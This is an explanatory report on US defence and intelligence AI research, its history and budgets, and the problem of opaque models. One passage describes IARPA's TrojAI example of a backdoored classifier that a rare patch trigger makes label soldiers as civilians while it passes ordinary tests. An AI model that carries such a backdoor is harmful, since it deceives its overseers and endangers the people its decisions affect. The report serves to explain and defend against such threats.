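# Military and intelligence AI research and the effort to understand machine decisions

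## The agencies, their programmes and the problem of opaque models

Armed forces and intelligence agencies fund, commission and carry out research on artificial intelligence (AI) systems that recognise, predict, plan and recommend. Defence money supported much of the field in its early decades. In the United States, military and intelligence agencies now also fund research into why an AI system produced a particular output. An analyst may pass on a machine's label for a vehicle, or a commander may act on a machine's list of likely targets, without any way to see the basis for either.

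People often claim that defence and intelligence agencies lead the field, both in AI generally and in understanding its decisions. Judging this claim requires knowing who these agencies are and what about current AI needs explaining. The American agencies come first because most of the public record is American.

### Who funds, buys, uses and tests

"Military AI" covers research, procurement and use, and people who argue about it often confuse the three. Research funding supports work that may fail. Procurement is the purchase of a product or service, often one that a company had already developed for other customers. Use begins when a soldier or analyst acts on a system's output. A large contract for a commercial product is evidence of purchasing, but it is very little evidence of who did the science.

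The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) funds high-risk research for the US Department of Defense. It runs no laboratories and pays universities and companies to do the work. According to *Reimagining the future of artificial intelligence for national security*, a DARPA overview from about 2024, the agency had more than 30 programmes exploring AI techniques, on topics including "explanation and assurance", and roughly 70% of all its programmes benefited from AI in some way. The 70% could include programmes that use AI only as a tool, such as an aircraft design project that uses machine learning but does not advance it. DARPA also runs small exploratory projects, which start within three months of the call for proposals and have 18 months to establish whether an idea is feasible. Its best-known work on understanding machine decisions is its explainable AI programme.

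The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA) does a similar job for the intelligence agencies. Its TrojAI programme looks for sabotage hidden inside finished models, and it divides the work in a typical way. According to IARPA's *TrojAI*, four outside organisations, including the research institute SRI International, received the main research contracts, and a separate group tested what they produced. The testers included the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a civilian agency in the Commerce Department.

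The Army, Navy and Air Force each have a research laboratory too. These laboratories employ their own scientists and also pay outside ones, and their work tends to relate more closely to the equipment their service uses.

The Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office, which dates from December 2021, mostly buys and deploys tools. Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026) reproduces a Pentagon release that describes the office's job as putting tools in the hands of troops "at speed and scale". Its best-known tool is the Maven Smart System, command and control software that also combines intelligence from many sources. The company Palantir built it. In July 2026 the Pentagon gave Accenture Federal Services an $821 million order for work on the War Data Platform, another of the office's systems. ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence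 Office* says the order covers data operations, tool integration, cybersecurity and a service desk. This work may be necessary for military AI, but hardly any of it is AI research. The office also runs GenAI.mil, which has offered generative AI models to Pentagon staff since December 2025.

Three intelligence agencies are relevant here mainly because they build, buy and use AI. The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts foreign communications, protects government networks and has a centre for the security of AI systems. The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) builds tools for its analysts and invests in young companies through In-Q-Tel, a non-profit. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency studies satellite and aerial images, and buys and runs models that identify objects in them.

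CAISI, the AI standards and testing centre inside NIST, was originally called the AI Safety Institute and is outside the armed forces and intelligence services. In May 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let it examine their models before release. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that CAISI had carried out more than 40 evaluations by then. Developers frequently provide versions with safeguards reduced or removed so that testers can see what the models can do without them. The arrangement depends largely on developers' cooperation. An executive order of June 2026 asks them for a month of access to advanced models before release, down from 90 days in an earlier draft, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026).

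### Two changes of name

The vocabulary in official American documents from late 2026 can mislead readers. On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), an executive order that tells federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" or "AI" in correspondence, websites, reports and policy documents. The order, printed in full in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, does not change earlier regulations, contracts or grants, so both terms will appear for years.

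The new term refers to the same technology. The order borrows the existing legal definition of AI, which is very broad. Business Today paraphrases it as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions to meet objectives set by people. Researchers use "superintelligence" to mean a hypothetical machine that outperforms people at practically everything, and a federal agency that adopts the new term is not claiming to have one. The order also gave the president's science adviser 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a new legal definition.

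The agencies have complied at different speeds. The Marine Corps told its personnel to switch on 23 October, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office* (2026). Its guidance leaves the rules on security, purchasing and responsible use unchanged. The Chief Digital and AI Office became the Super Intelligence Office on 13 November. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* gives CAISI's new name as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. This report uses "AI" and "CAISI" outside quotations and titles because they remain clearer.

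"Department of War" and "Department of Defense" both refer to the Pentagon. An order of September 2025 permitted it to call itself the Department of War, but only Congress can change the legal name. The House passed a defence bill containing the change by 216 votes to 212, as Freking reported in *House votes to adopt Department of War renaming in annual defense bill* (2026). In late October a Pentagon spokesman was still pressing Congress to make the change, according to Defence24's *Trouble at the US Department of War. Are Trump’s plans falling apart?* (2026).

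### How training produces an opaque model

Most of the AI at issue uses neural networks, which are long chains of fairly simple arithmetic. A photograph enters the network as a list of numbers recording the brightness of each colour at each point. The first layer multiplies these by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the products, and (in one common design) replaces any negative sum with zero. The next layer does the same to the results. In symbols, such a layer turns its input *x* into *h* = max(0, *Wx* + *c*), where *W* is a table of weights and *c* is a list of offsets. The last layer produces a score for each possible label, and the label with the highest score is the network's answer.

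Nobody chooses the weights by hand. They usually start as random numbers. A training program runs labelled photographs through the network and computes a loss *L*, a number that is large when the correct label received a low score. For each weight *w* it then calculates whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss, and it moves the weight a small step in the direction that lowers it:

*w* ← *w* − *η* · ∂*L*/∂*w*

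Here *η* is the step size. The program repeats this update many times. The loss depends only on the outputs, so using any pattern that accompanies the right label in the training photographs will lower it, whether or not a person would accept that pattern as a reason.

In an invented example, a contractor has to build a classifier that tells tanks from trucks, but the photographers happened to photograph every tank on sand and every truck on tarmac. Two numbers describe each photograph. The outline *s* is +1 if the shape looks like a tank and −1 if it looks like a truck. Netting and bad angles make it wrong in one photograph in five. The ground *g* is +1 for sand and −1 for tarmac. The model computes *z* = *ps* + *qg*, where *p* and *q* are its weights, and answers "tank" when *z* is positive. The label *y* is +1 for a real tank and −1 for a real truck. A standard loss is ln(1 + e^(−*yz*)),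 averaged over all the photographs.

Both weights start at zero, and the first training step has size 1. At zero, each photograph's contribution to the update is scaled by ½. The outline matches the label in 80% of the photographs and not in the other 20%, so *p* rises to ½ × (0.8 − 0.2) = 0.3. The ground always matches, so *q* rises to 0.5. After a second step, *p* is about 0.46 and *q* about 0.84. If training continues, *p* settles at about 0.7 while *q* keeps growing.

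Since *q* is always the larger of the two, the ground determines every classification, whatever the outline. The classifier is right on 100% of new photographs from the same two sites. If the tanks are on tarmac and the trucks are on sand, it gets every vehicle wrong. With the weights from the first step, even a tank with a perfectly clear outline scores 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2 and is classified as a truck. A rule that used only the outline would have scored 80% in both arrangements, but the contractor would have rejected it because it scored lower than the classifier on the original test.

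With two weights anyone can spot the trouble, since 0.5 is bigger than 0.3 and both numbers have names. A real classifier has far more weights, and they have no names. A colour photograph 200 points wide and 200 high contains 120,000 numbers, so a fully connected first layer of 1,000 units already has 120 million weights, none of them labelled "sand". The response to sand may be spread across thousands of weights that also help recognise other things. A weight's position in the table doesn't reveal its role either, because shuffling the 1,000 units along with their connections makes the table look completely different without changing the network's answers. Such a model is opaque in the sense that anyone can observe its outputs but nobody can find the reasons for them by inspecting its parts.

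An enemy can also create such a defect, called a backdoor or Trojan, deliberately. In IARPA's example, a model distinguishes possible soldiers from civilians by their fatigues, but a saboteur has trained it to classify anyone wearing a certain military patch as a civilian. The trigger has to be rare in normal conditions, so the model passes ordinary tests. Cleaning the training data would help in principle, but IARPA considers the huge public data sets used to train many models impractical to secure. A backdoor may also survive when a developer adapts someone else's model for a new task.

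### What it would mean to understand a decision

Suppose the contractor adds a feature that highlights the part of the photograph "responsible" for each answer, and it highlights the turret. This is an explanation, meaning an account of the decision given to a user, but it is wrong because the model relied on the sand. A faithful explanation matches the computation that produced the answer, so here it would highlight the ground. The unfaithful explanation may well be more convincing, since a person would look at the turret.

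Interpretability is the study of how a model produces its behaviour. To test from the outside whether a model relies on sand to recognise a tank, researchers can paste the same tank onto tarmac, change nothing else, and see whether the answer changes. They can also look inside the network for units that respond to sand, switch them off, and measure whether the behaviour changes as predicted. This second approach, called causal interpretability, requires more than finding units that respond to sand, because a unit can do so without influencing the answer.

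Assurance is distinct from explanation and consists of documented evidence that a system will perform as required in stated conditions. A buyer might demand an error rate below 5% on sand, tarmac and snow, by day and at night. Enough well-chosen tests could support that claim without anyone learning how the classifier works. Conversely, a researcher who proves that the classifier relies on sand has a faithful explanation and a very good reason to reject the classifier, but still has no measured error rate for snow.

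With the company Scale AI, CAISI produced DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could serve harmless or harmful ends. Scale ran roughly 30 leading models on it. They were right about half the time, and the best reached about 67%. More surprisingly, FedScoop reported that models still answered most of the questions they had classed as potentially dual-use, and that refusals did not become more common as the risk rose and the benefit fell. This matters to anyone relying on models to recognise dangerous questions and refuse them. Behavioural testing does not show what inside the models separates the classification from the decision to answer, which is a question for interpretability.

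### The evidence and what secrecy removes from it

The claim of defence leadership combines several questions that call for different evidence. The history of the field and the budget documents show who paid, and for what. Official rules show what agencies require of the systems they buy, but not whether those systems meet the requirements. Experiments with human users test whether explanations improve decisions. Contests to find backdoors, studies of the internal workings of large models and mathematical proofs test how much anyone can establish about a model itself. Simulated crises show how language models behave when the stakes are imaginary. Records of systems in service are the closest evidence to real use, but also the least complete. Material from China, Britain and other states shows how far the American case generalises.

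Secrecy limits what outsiders can learn about this work, but unevenly. Research tends to be the most open part, because much of it is done in universities that want to publish. IARPA put TrojAI's contest results on a public leaderboard and links to the data sets and a final report. Spending is harder to follow, since the US intelligence agencies publish a yearly total with almost no breakdown. CAISI's agreements allow for testing in classified settings, where outsiders may learn that a test took place but not its results. Edwards (2026), in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*, mentions a joint project with the non-profit OpenMined on evaluating AI systems while keeping data confidential, which might eventually ease the problem a little.

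How AI is used is the most hidden part of this work, and the Pentagon has lately disclosed less about who is in charge of it. After the Chief Digital and AI Office was renamed, its website stopped listing anyone below the top two officials, Vincent reported in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (2026). Pentagon spokespeople would not confirm who directs the Maven programme. An anonymous source told Vincent that the director appointed that summer had left and that several other senior posts were empty.

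A classified laboratory may have methods for reading a model's reasons that no university has matched, or it may have run tests that went badly and never disclosed the results. An agency's silence is therefore weak evidence either that it has done nothing or that it is ahead.

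## The historical record of defence leadership in AI research

DARPA has long been credited with leadership in AI, including in its own publications. In *A Protean Technology*, an article in a volume on the agency's first sixty years, Everett wrote that DARPA had been at the forefront of establishing the field's foundations since 1963. The claim is hard to check because "leadership" can mean at least four things.

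An agency leads in funding if it pays for most of the research. It leads in capability if the best systems come from its laboratories or its contractors. It leads in its choice of problems if it backs work that other funders neglect and that work turns out to matter. It leads in adoption if its soldiers or analysts use AI before other people do. An agency can lead in just one of these senses. For example, a small agency with good judgement could lead in its choice of problems while paying for very little of the field's research.

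### Early patronage

AI research began mostly with private support. Claude Shannon, a mathematician at Bell Laboratories, published two papers on chess-playing machines in 1950. The Rockefeller Foundation gave $7,500 for the 1956 summer workshop at Dartmouth that launched the field, and IBM sent researchers to it, according to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), a study of government support for computing.

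The Air Force paid for almost all of the Logic Theorist, a program that proved theorems in mathematical logic and that many people regard as the first successful AI program. IBM, meanwhile, lost interest in AI, and an internal report from around 1960 strongly opposed broad support for it.

In 1962 ARPA, as DARPA was called until 1972, opened an office for computing research under the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider. He argued that AI was a key to better military command systems, and interpreted this broadly enough to fund work on language, pattern recognition and automatic proof. Project MAC, a computing programme at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), spent about a third of its $2.3 million a year on AI, with few specific objectives. Carnegie Tech (later Carnegie Mellon), Stanford and what is now SRI International also became major AI centres with ARPA funding. *Strategic Computing*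 (Roland and Shiman, 2002) quotes Allen Newell, a co-author of the Logic Theorist, as saying that researchers at Carnegie told ARPA in general terms what they planned, and once they had the money did what they thought was right.

The National Research Council concluded that DARPA provided the bulk of American support for AI research from the 1960s through the 1990s. Its account relies heavily on published histories and on interviews with leaders of AI research centres, who had reason to think well of their patron. That might colour its judgement of what the money achieved, but the sums themselves are on firmer ground. It gives these figures for federal spending on AI research, in millions of dollars:

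| Funder | 1984, basic | 1984, applied | 1988, basic | 1988, applied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DARPA | 21.6 | 56 | 36 | 151 |
| Rest of the Pentagon | 10.5 | 0.5 | 15 | 27 |
| Civilian agencies | 12 | 5 | 35 | 10 |
| Total | 44.1 | 61.5 | 86 | 188 |

The Pentagon paid about 84% of the federal total in both years. Its share of basic research fell from 73% to 59%, although the line between basic and applied work was somewhat arbitrary. The table excludes companies' spending on their own research, so it doesn't show the Pentagon's share of all American AI funding. The case for defence leadership is stronger for universities, because the National Research Council found that the federal government supplied the vast majority of their computing research funds.

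### Why the Pentagon paid early

A company has to expect a return that it can collect. If it trains a graduate student who then joins a rival, or publishes a method that everyone copies, much of the benefit goes elsewhere. A government can count both outcomes as gains for the country. DARPA could also tolerate failing most of the time, at a rate Roland and Shiman put at perhaps 85%. Cheney and Van Atta, in *The DARPA Model for Transformative Technologies*, observe that its programmes often look unconventional and differ from what other public or private funders normally choose.

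In 1971 Lawrence Roberts, who then ran the computing office at ARPA (later DARPA), committed $3 million a year for five years to programs that could understand continuous speech. A National Academy of Sciences committee had advised against it. Roberts wanted a vocabulary of 10,000 words spoken by anyone, but his advisers persuaded him to accept 1,000 words, a few speakers and a quiet room. Carnegie Mellon's HARPY system came closest to the goal and may have exceeded it. But nobody had settled the details of the tests in advance, so the researchers and DARPA's managers could not agree on whether the programme had succeeded. DARPA ended it without the planned second phase.

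IBM and other companies continued the research. DARPA returned on a large scale only in 1984, this time with evaluation methods agreed beforehand. In 1997, 26 years after Roberts's first commitment, Dragon Systems launched dictation software for continuous speech with a vocabulary of 23,000 words. Its founders had worked on the problem at Carnegie Mellon in the 1970s. DARPA chose the problem early and against expert advice, but some companies kept working on it during the roughly eight years before the agency's large-scale return.

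DARPA's support doesn't guarantee a military buyer, because DARPA doesn't command the armed services and they can decline what it offers. Roland and Shiman write that in the 1980s DARPA had to invent uses for intelligent machines, much as the first electricity companies had to invent customers. DARPA's support can also harm a company. Thinking Machines, which made computers with thousands of processors working at once, filed for bankruptcy in 1994, and some observers believe that this support had shielded it from ordinary market pressure for too long.

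### The cuts of the 1970s and the charge of narrowness

During the Vietnam War, Congress passed the Mansfield Amendment, which restricted the Pentagon to research with a direct and apparent military use. Congress repealed it the following year, but the Pentagon kept the policies it had adopted to comply. In 1973 the British mathematician James Lighthill wrote a sceptical survey of AI for his country's research council that was especially harsh on robotics. An American panel raised some of the same doubts, and DARPA moved money out of robotics.

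George Heilmeier, DARPA's director from 1975 to 1977, asked what was new about every proposal, how anyone would measure its success and what the intermediate tests would be. AI researchers told him that his job was to get the money to good people without asking questions, which he thought irresponsible. The share of the computing office's money that went to basic research fell from about 60% at the start of the 1970s to 42% in the 1980 budget.

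The shift of money from long-range projects to applications such as a simulated Navy command centre is good evidence that military aims changed the mix of work. Critics take it as proof that those aims narrowed the science, but it is less clear whether the science suffered overall. Roland and Shiman report that Heilmeier's demands forced some useful reforms on the field.

The research was also narrow for a reason that had little to do with military aims. In the 1960s, when funding was generous, most of the computing office's money went to a few institutions, and the office usually invited researchers it already funded to become its managers. Licklider apparently reviewed the Project MAC proposal without outside advice, and he later returned to MIT to direct the project. An unfashionable idea from a less prestigious university would have struggled to get serious consideration even if nobody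 had asked about weapons. A civilian agency that dominated the field's funding could have had the same effect.

Speech research supplies evidence on both sides. Dragon's founders used statistics to calculate which words were likely to follow one another and matched them to sounds, while most of their colleagues were trying to give the machine knowledge of grammar and of the speaker. The statistical method drew heavily on the work of people outside AI, but it soon outperformed its competitors within a DARPA-funded programme. However, the National Research Council thought that the agency's later annual evaluations, which spread successful techniques very quickly, may have reduced the range of approaches that people tried.

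### A billion dollars for machine intelligence

The Strategic Computing Initiative of 1983 is the largest historical test of defence leadership in AI research. Japan had announced a ten-year programme to build computers with human intelligence, and the Reagan administration was increasing defence spending. DARPA proposed to advance chips, computer design and AI software together and combine them into machines that could see, hear, speak and reason.

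The plan left a disagreement unresolved. Robert Kahn, who ran the computing office, wanted to build a broad base of technology and see what it made possible, while Robert Cooper, DARPA's director, thought Congress would pay only for products with deadlines. DARPA therefore promised in the published plan to deliver a driverless vehicle for the Army, an assistant for Air Force pilots and a battle management system for the Navy. Each depended on software and hardware that other contractors had yet to invent.

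According to DARPA's accounts, the cost was $1,000,417,775.68 over eleven years, a figure Roland obtained through a freedom of information request. Secret funds also moved into and out of the budget, and a former DARPA official estimated that they roughly cancelled out.

The Navy got two working expert systems, programs that apply specialists' rules to planning and analysis. DARPA cancelled the pilot's assistant after it had produced some useful components. It also cancelled the Army's vehicle, although Carnegie Mellon continued a related line of experimental vehicles. Work on speech and natural language met or exceeded the goals set in 1983, but computer vision and the attempt to build a general-purpose expert system fell well short. Computers with many processors became practical, but they were very hard to program. As the original goal came to seem less attainable, DARPA moved its effort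 towards raw computing speed. The programme ended almost unnoticed on 30 June 1993.

War on the Rocks describes this as an eventual collapse. Roland and Shiman think DARPA probably spent the money as effectively as any government research programme, but they agree that it never achieved machine intelligence. Their verdict carries more weight than most because of how the book came about. DARPA commissioned the history, argued with the historians' university over who would control the findings, and then withdrew its support because a new office director reasoned that a favourable book would look like a whitewash and that the agency's enemies would use an unfavourable one. The historians never got full access to the files, and they found better documents in former employees' garages and attics than in DARPA's records.

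Bowen's review of the book, *Billion-buck voyage into unknown*, points out that Tim Berners-Lee developed the World Wide Web with almost no funding while Strategic Computing was spending huge sums on AI. This is a fair objection to the idea that big programmes find the important problems, but it counts more against Strategic Computing than against DARPA. The Web ran on the internet, which DARPA's *ARPANET* (2020) traces to research the agency had funded since the 1960s, and DARPA's managers had kept networking out of Strategic Computing for most of the programme's life.

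### DART, CALO and the Grand Challenges

The Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool (DART) helped military planners schedule the movement of people and equipment from Europe to Saudi Arabia for the 1991 Gulf War. According to Hedberg (2002), a programme manager at the contractor BBN had the idea as the American build-up was getting under way. But according to the Wikipedia article *Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool*, BBN and a partner showed officials an early version in July 1990, before Iraq invaded Kuwait, and a later burst of work produced a usable prototype within eight weeks. If the July date is right, the idea came before the build-up, and the war only sped up DART's development.

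DART's fame rests on the claim that within a few months it paid back everything DARPA had invested in AI over 30 years. Hedberg attributes this claim to Victor Reis, the agency's director at the time. Roland and Shiman relay a more modest version, in which DART justified the AI spending of Strategic Computing alone. The two versions differ by some twenty years of spending. Checking either would require an estimate of what the deployment would have cost with the older planning methods, and Reis was hardly a neutral witness. The evidence for early adoption is much better, since US Transportation Command received a working AI tool in time for a war.

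In 2003, DARPA launched CALO, a project to build a software assistant that could learn. TechTalks' *Inside DARPA's effort to create explainable artificial intelligence* credits it with ushering in the era of Siri and other voice assistants, and DARPA claims to have developed the technology that led to Siri. SRI International ran the project and spun Siri off as a company, which Apple bought in 2010. Siri did grow out of CALO, but turning a research assistant into a feature on millions of phones took a good deal of commercial work.

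DARPA's Grand Challenge of 2004 was a race for driverless vehicles across the Mojave Desert, and no vehicle finished. Five finished the following year's race, and people from those teams went on to lead commercial projects. DARPA says it started the research field behind self-driving cars. Its support for the field goes back at least to the cancelled Army vehicle of the 1980s, so a fair account of the investment has to include that failure as well as the races.

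CALO and the Grand Challenges are good evidence that DARPA picked useful problems before there was much of a market. They provide little evidence about military adoption, because the best-known products that followed went to consumers.

### When companies took the lead

Companies overtook the government in computing long before they did in AI. Roland and Shiman put the federal share of national spending on computing research at about two-thirds in the 1950s, half by 1965, a quarter by 1975 and 15% by 1979. The government also owned more than half of all American computers in the 1950s but only 5% in 1975. When Kahn was planning what became Strategic Computing, he missed or underrated the personal computer, and companies competing in that market eventually spent far more on research than DARPA's billion dollars.

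For decades AI research produced little that firms could sell, so commercial interest came late. Firms began building AI into other products in the 1980s and 1990s. Between 1976 and 1997 IBM received 297 US patents related to AI, Hitachi 192 and Motorola 114, and no government agency appears among the twenty leading holders listed by the National Research Council. Patents are a poor measure of scientific leadership because funding agencies have little reason to file them, but they do indicate where people expected to make money.

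By the time large language models arrived, companies were doing the central work. Google researchers published the transformer, the network design behind most of these models, in 2017. In 2026 the government depends on companies, the reverse of the 1960s. CAISI relies on developers' cooperation to test new models before release, and a company can refuse military work, as Google did when it declined to extend its contract for Project Maven. The public record contains no sign of a secret government model that outperforms the commercial ones, though one is conceivable.

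Comparing DARPA's research staff with the companies' would be misleading, because DARPA has no laboratories of its own. It influenced the workforce by building up university centres that trained large numbers of AI doctoral graduates. Many of those graduates took their methods into industry, so the companies' lead rests partly on people whose education the Pentagon paid for.

The study of machine decisions has moved in the same direction, though less completely. When DARPA started its explainable AI programme in 2016, it chose to serve AI users who were not experts. David Gunning, the programme's manager, told TechTalks that he was glad to have left tools for developers to others. By then Google had released some, as had IBM with Harvard. Looking inside a model requires its weights, which the companies with the most capable models mostly keep private. Their own researchers can therefore run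 experiments that a university team with a DARPA contract cannot, and Anthropic, among others, now publishes such studies of its own models.

### What the successes can prove

DARPA's directors do not mention Strategic Computing when they list the agency's achievements for Congress, according to Roland and Shiman. Any funder would do the same, but such omissions make lists of successes nearly useless for judging how well an agency chooses projects. Suppose that DARPA funds 80 of a country's 100 AI projects, and that every project has a 15% chance of success whoever funds it. On average, 15 projects will succeed, and 12 of them will be DARPA's. A history of those 12 would make DARPA look very good at choosing projects, even though it had more successes only because it funded more projects.

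To tell whether DARPA's successes reflect good judgement or just the amount of research it funded, a historian would need to know which projects failed, which proposals DARPA turned down, and what became of similar work under other funders. Some of that information is secret. Even the National Science and Technology Council's *2020–2024 Progress Report* (2024), which describes federal AI research agency by agency, leaves out classified activities, and its spending totals cover only unclassified investment.

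This objection does not affect the claim of leadership in funding, which depends on the amount spent rather than the results. The Pentagon was the main funder of American academic AI from the 1960s into the 1990s. Some of its choices of problem also look good, especially speech, where DARPA went ahead against expert advice, but nobody has shown that its choices were better on average than other funders'. DART and the Navy's expert systems are examples of early adoption, but they do not show that the military generally adopted AI early. Leadership in capability has the least support. DARPA's contractors built some of the best research systems of their time, including HARPY, but the most capable general-purpose models known in 2026 come from companies.

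## What budget documents show about spending and priorities

The Pentagon was the main funder of American academic AI for roughly three decades. It is hard to tell from headlines whether it still is, because they mix up requests, appropriations and spending. A request is what the president asks Congress for, and an appropriation is a law that allows an agency to commit money. Spending follows when the agency signs contracts and pays its bills, sometimes years later. Most of the very large figures for military AI published in 2026 come from a request.

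That request is for $1.45 trillion for the Pentagon in fiscal 2027, which began on 1 October 2026. Officials tend to round it to $1.5 trillion. Congress votes every year on discretionary money, which makes up $1.1 trillion of the request. The other $350 billion is mandatory money, which needs a separate law passed by reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate approve certain spending by a simple majority. Republicans used reconciliation in the previous budget cycle to add roughly $150 billion for defence, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*.

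### The lines for AI and autonomy

The clearest breakdown is in the Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026). Its section on next-generation technology and autonomy totals $102.5 billion, divided as follows:

| Item | Request, $ billion | Account | Name of the budget line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone Dominance | 53.6 | Research and development | Defense Autonomous Warfare Group |
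| Sovereign AI infrastructure | 29.5 | Procurement | Major Equipment, OSD |
| Sovereign AI infrastructure | 12.3 | Operation and maintenance | Defense Information Systems Agency |
| Sovereign AI infrastructure | 4.2 | Procurement | Sovereign Artificial Intelligence (AI) Infrastructure |
| AI-enabled deterrence | 2.4 | Research and development | Multi-Domain Joint Operations |
| AI Pace Setting Projects | 0.5 | Research and development | Alpha-1 Development Activities |

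All the funding in the table depends on reconciliation. Only the $4.2 billion line has AI in its name, so searching the line titles for that term would find about 4% of the money.

The Pentagon has been buying clusters of AI chips piecemeal, and it wants $46 billion to build a shared stock of computing power. The plan includes regional computing centres in the United States and abroad, a core facility for training models, and containerised computers for units in the field. Some of the money would pay for facilities that contractors own and run, so the infrastructure would not be wholly "sovereign", or government-owned.

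Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request to build U.S. Military’s own AI infrastructure* correctly reported that the $4.2 billion line had no money in fiscal 2025 or 2026 and has no discretionary money in the 2027 request. However, it treated that line as the entire programme and missed the other $41.8 billion. The $29.5 billion is especially easy to miss because it sits on a general equipment line for the Office of the Secretary of Defense (OSD). *How Congress Is reshaping the Pentagon’s FY27 spending plans* (McDougal, 2026) lists $30.5 billion of OSD equipment among the biggest losses if reconciliation fails, but doesn't mention AI. That figure matches the $29.5 billion plus $1 billion for an investment fund on the same line.

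The trade publication MeriTalk and a guide from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, *Understanding the President’s FY 2027 Budget Request for the Department of War*, both give a different total, $58.5 billion for AI and joint command and control. Joint command and control connects the sensors, headquarters and weapons of all the services. The total includes the $46 billion, which MeriTalk describes as a multi-year effort to build a "sovereign AI arsenal". At least 79% of the $58.5 billion therefore depends on reconciliation. If the total also includes the deterrence work and the Pace Setting Projects, the share is 84%.

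That leaves between $9.6 billion and $12.5 billion in regular annual funding, some of which would buy finished software. The Pentagon wants more than $2 billion for command-and-control licences and engineering support, including more than $1.5 billion to give more people access to Maven, according to PubKGroup's *Cybersecurity, Privacy, & AI*.

### The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group

The largest item in the table belongs to the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (called a "Working Group" in some documents). The Pentagon set it up in 2025 to succeed Replicator, a Biden-era initiative to field thousands of cheap drones. According to DefenseScoop's *DOD moves to make its largest-ever investment in drones and anti-drone weapons* (2026), the group received $225.9 million in fiscal 2026 and would get up to $54.6 billion in fiscal 2027, about 240 times as much.

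Published figures for this money range from $39.2 billion to more than $74 billion. They appear to cover different things:

| Published figure | What it appears to cover |
|---|---|
| $39.2 billion | The group's mandatory money, without defences against drones |
| Roughly $50 billion | The group's mandatory money, loosely rounded |
| $53.6 billion | The group's mandatory money in full |
| $54 billion | Autonomous and remotely operated systems across the Pentagon, without defences against drones |
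| $54.6 billion, or "nearly $55 billion" | The group's mandatory money plus about $1 billion |
| More than $70 billion, or more than $74 billion | All drone and counter-drone systems across the Pentagon |

The reported figures for drone and counter-drone spending are mostly consistent. The $53.6 billion for the drone initiative includes $14.4 billion for defences against drones, and subtracting that gives the $39.2 billion that MeriTalk reports. MeriTalk's $54 billion is probably the $39.2 billion plus about $14.8 billion from other programmes, rather than a rounding of $53.6 billion. Adding MeriTalk's $20.6 billion for all counter-drone work to its $54 billion gives $74.6 billion. Jules Hurst, who was performing the duties of Pentagon comptroller, gave reporters figures that add up to the same total, with $53.6 billion for the drone initiative and $21 billion for other drone and counter-drone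 programmes. ExecutiveGov's *Trump’s FY27 Budget Proposal Includes $1.5T for Pentagon* gives the total as "more than $74 billion".

The source of the extra $1 billion in the $54.6 billion figure is less clear. It is probably discretionary money, because DefenseScoop took the figure from a document on research and development across the whole Pentagon. McDougal, however, counts the full $54.6 billion as dependent on reconciliation.

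In October 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth asked for roughly $50 billion through reconciliation for autonomous systems. ExecutiveGov's *Pentagon Eyes $50B to Scale Autonomous Weapons Production* treats the money as separate from the 2027 request. That is probably a mistake, since the mandatory part of the request already included $53.6 billion for the same purpose.

All $53.6 billion of the group's mandatory money is in a research and development account, but most of it would buy equipment and services. The Pentagon plans to spend $16.9 billion on unmanned systems, $14.4 billion on defences against drones, $13.5 billion on logistics, and $4.3 billion on personnel, exercises and upkeep. The remaining $4.5 billion, about 8%, would pay for the software and interfaces that let autonomous systems work together. Lieutenant General Steven Whitney, who presented the request with Hurst, argued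 that research money suits small purchases of equipment that changes within weeks. That is a reasonable way to buy drones, but it means that most of the total should not be counted as AI research.

The label is misleading for larger sums too. The mandatory request puts $100.5 billion into research and development accounts that serve the Pentagon as a whole. About 94% of that money is for either the autonomous warfare group or a programme that supports mineral supplies and defence manufacturing.

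GovCIO Media's *FY27 Budget Maps Out Plans for Federal IT Modernization* puts the total research and development request at $210.4 billion, up from $144.9 billion in fiscal 2026. This total cannot include all $100.5 billion of the mandatory money, because adding that to the armed services' own research budgets of about $153 billion would give more than $250 billion.

MeriTalk reports $25.7 billion for "science and technology", the category that covers earlier-stage research, and names hypersonic defence, batteries and nuclear energy as priorities. Army science and technology would fall from about $4 billion to $2.9 billion, even though the Army's total budget would rise from $204.9 billion to $252.8 billion. These figures don't separate out AI research, which might grow while the rest shrinks, but they show that a record military budget doesn't necessarily mean more money for early research.

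### What Congress has enacted

By early December 2026 Congress had passed neither a full-year defence appropriation for fiscal 2027 nor the reconciliation bill. A stopgap continuing resolution was funding the government until 11 December, with most programmes held at fiscal 2026 levels. GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* reports that agencies cannot begin any project that had no appropriation in fiscal 2026. This appears to block the sovereign AI line. The House Appropriations Committee's *Continuing Appropriations Act, 2027 Section-by-Section Summary* says the Pentagon also cannot speed up existing production, so the autonomous warfare group could not simply start buying drones on the scale it had planned.

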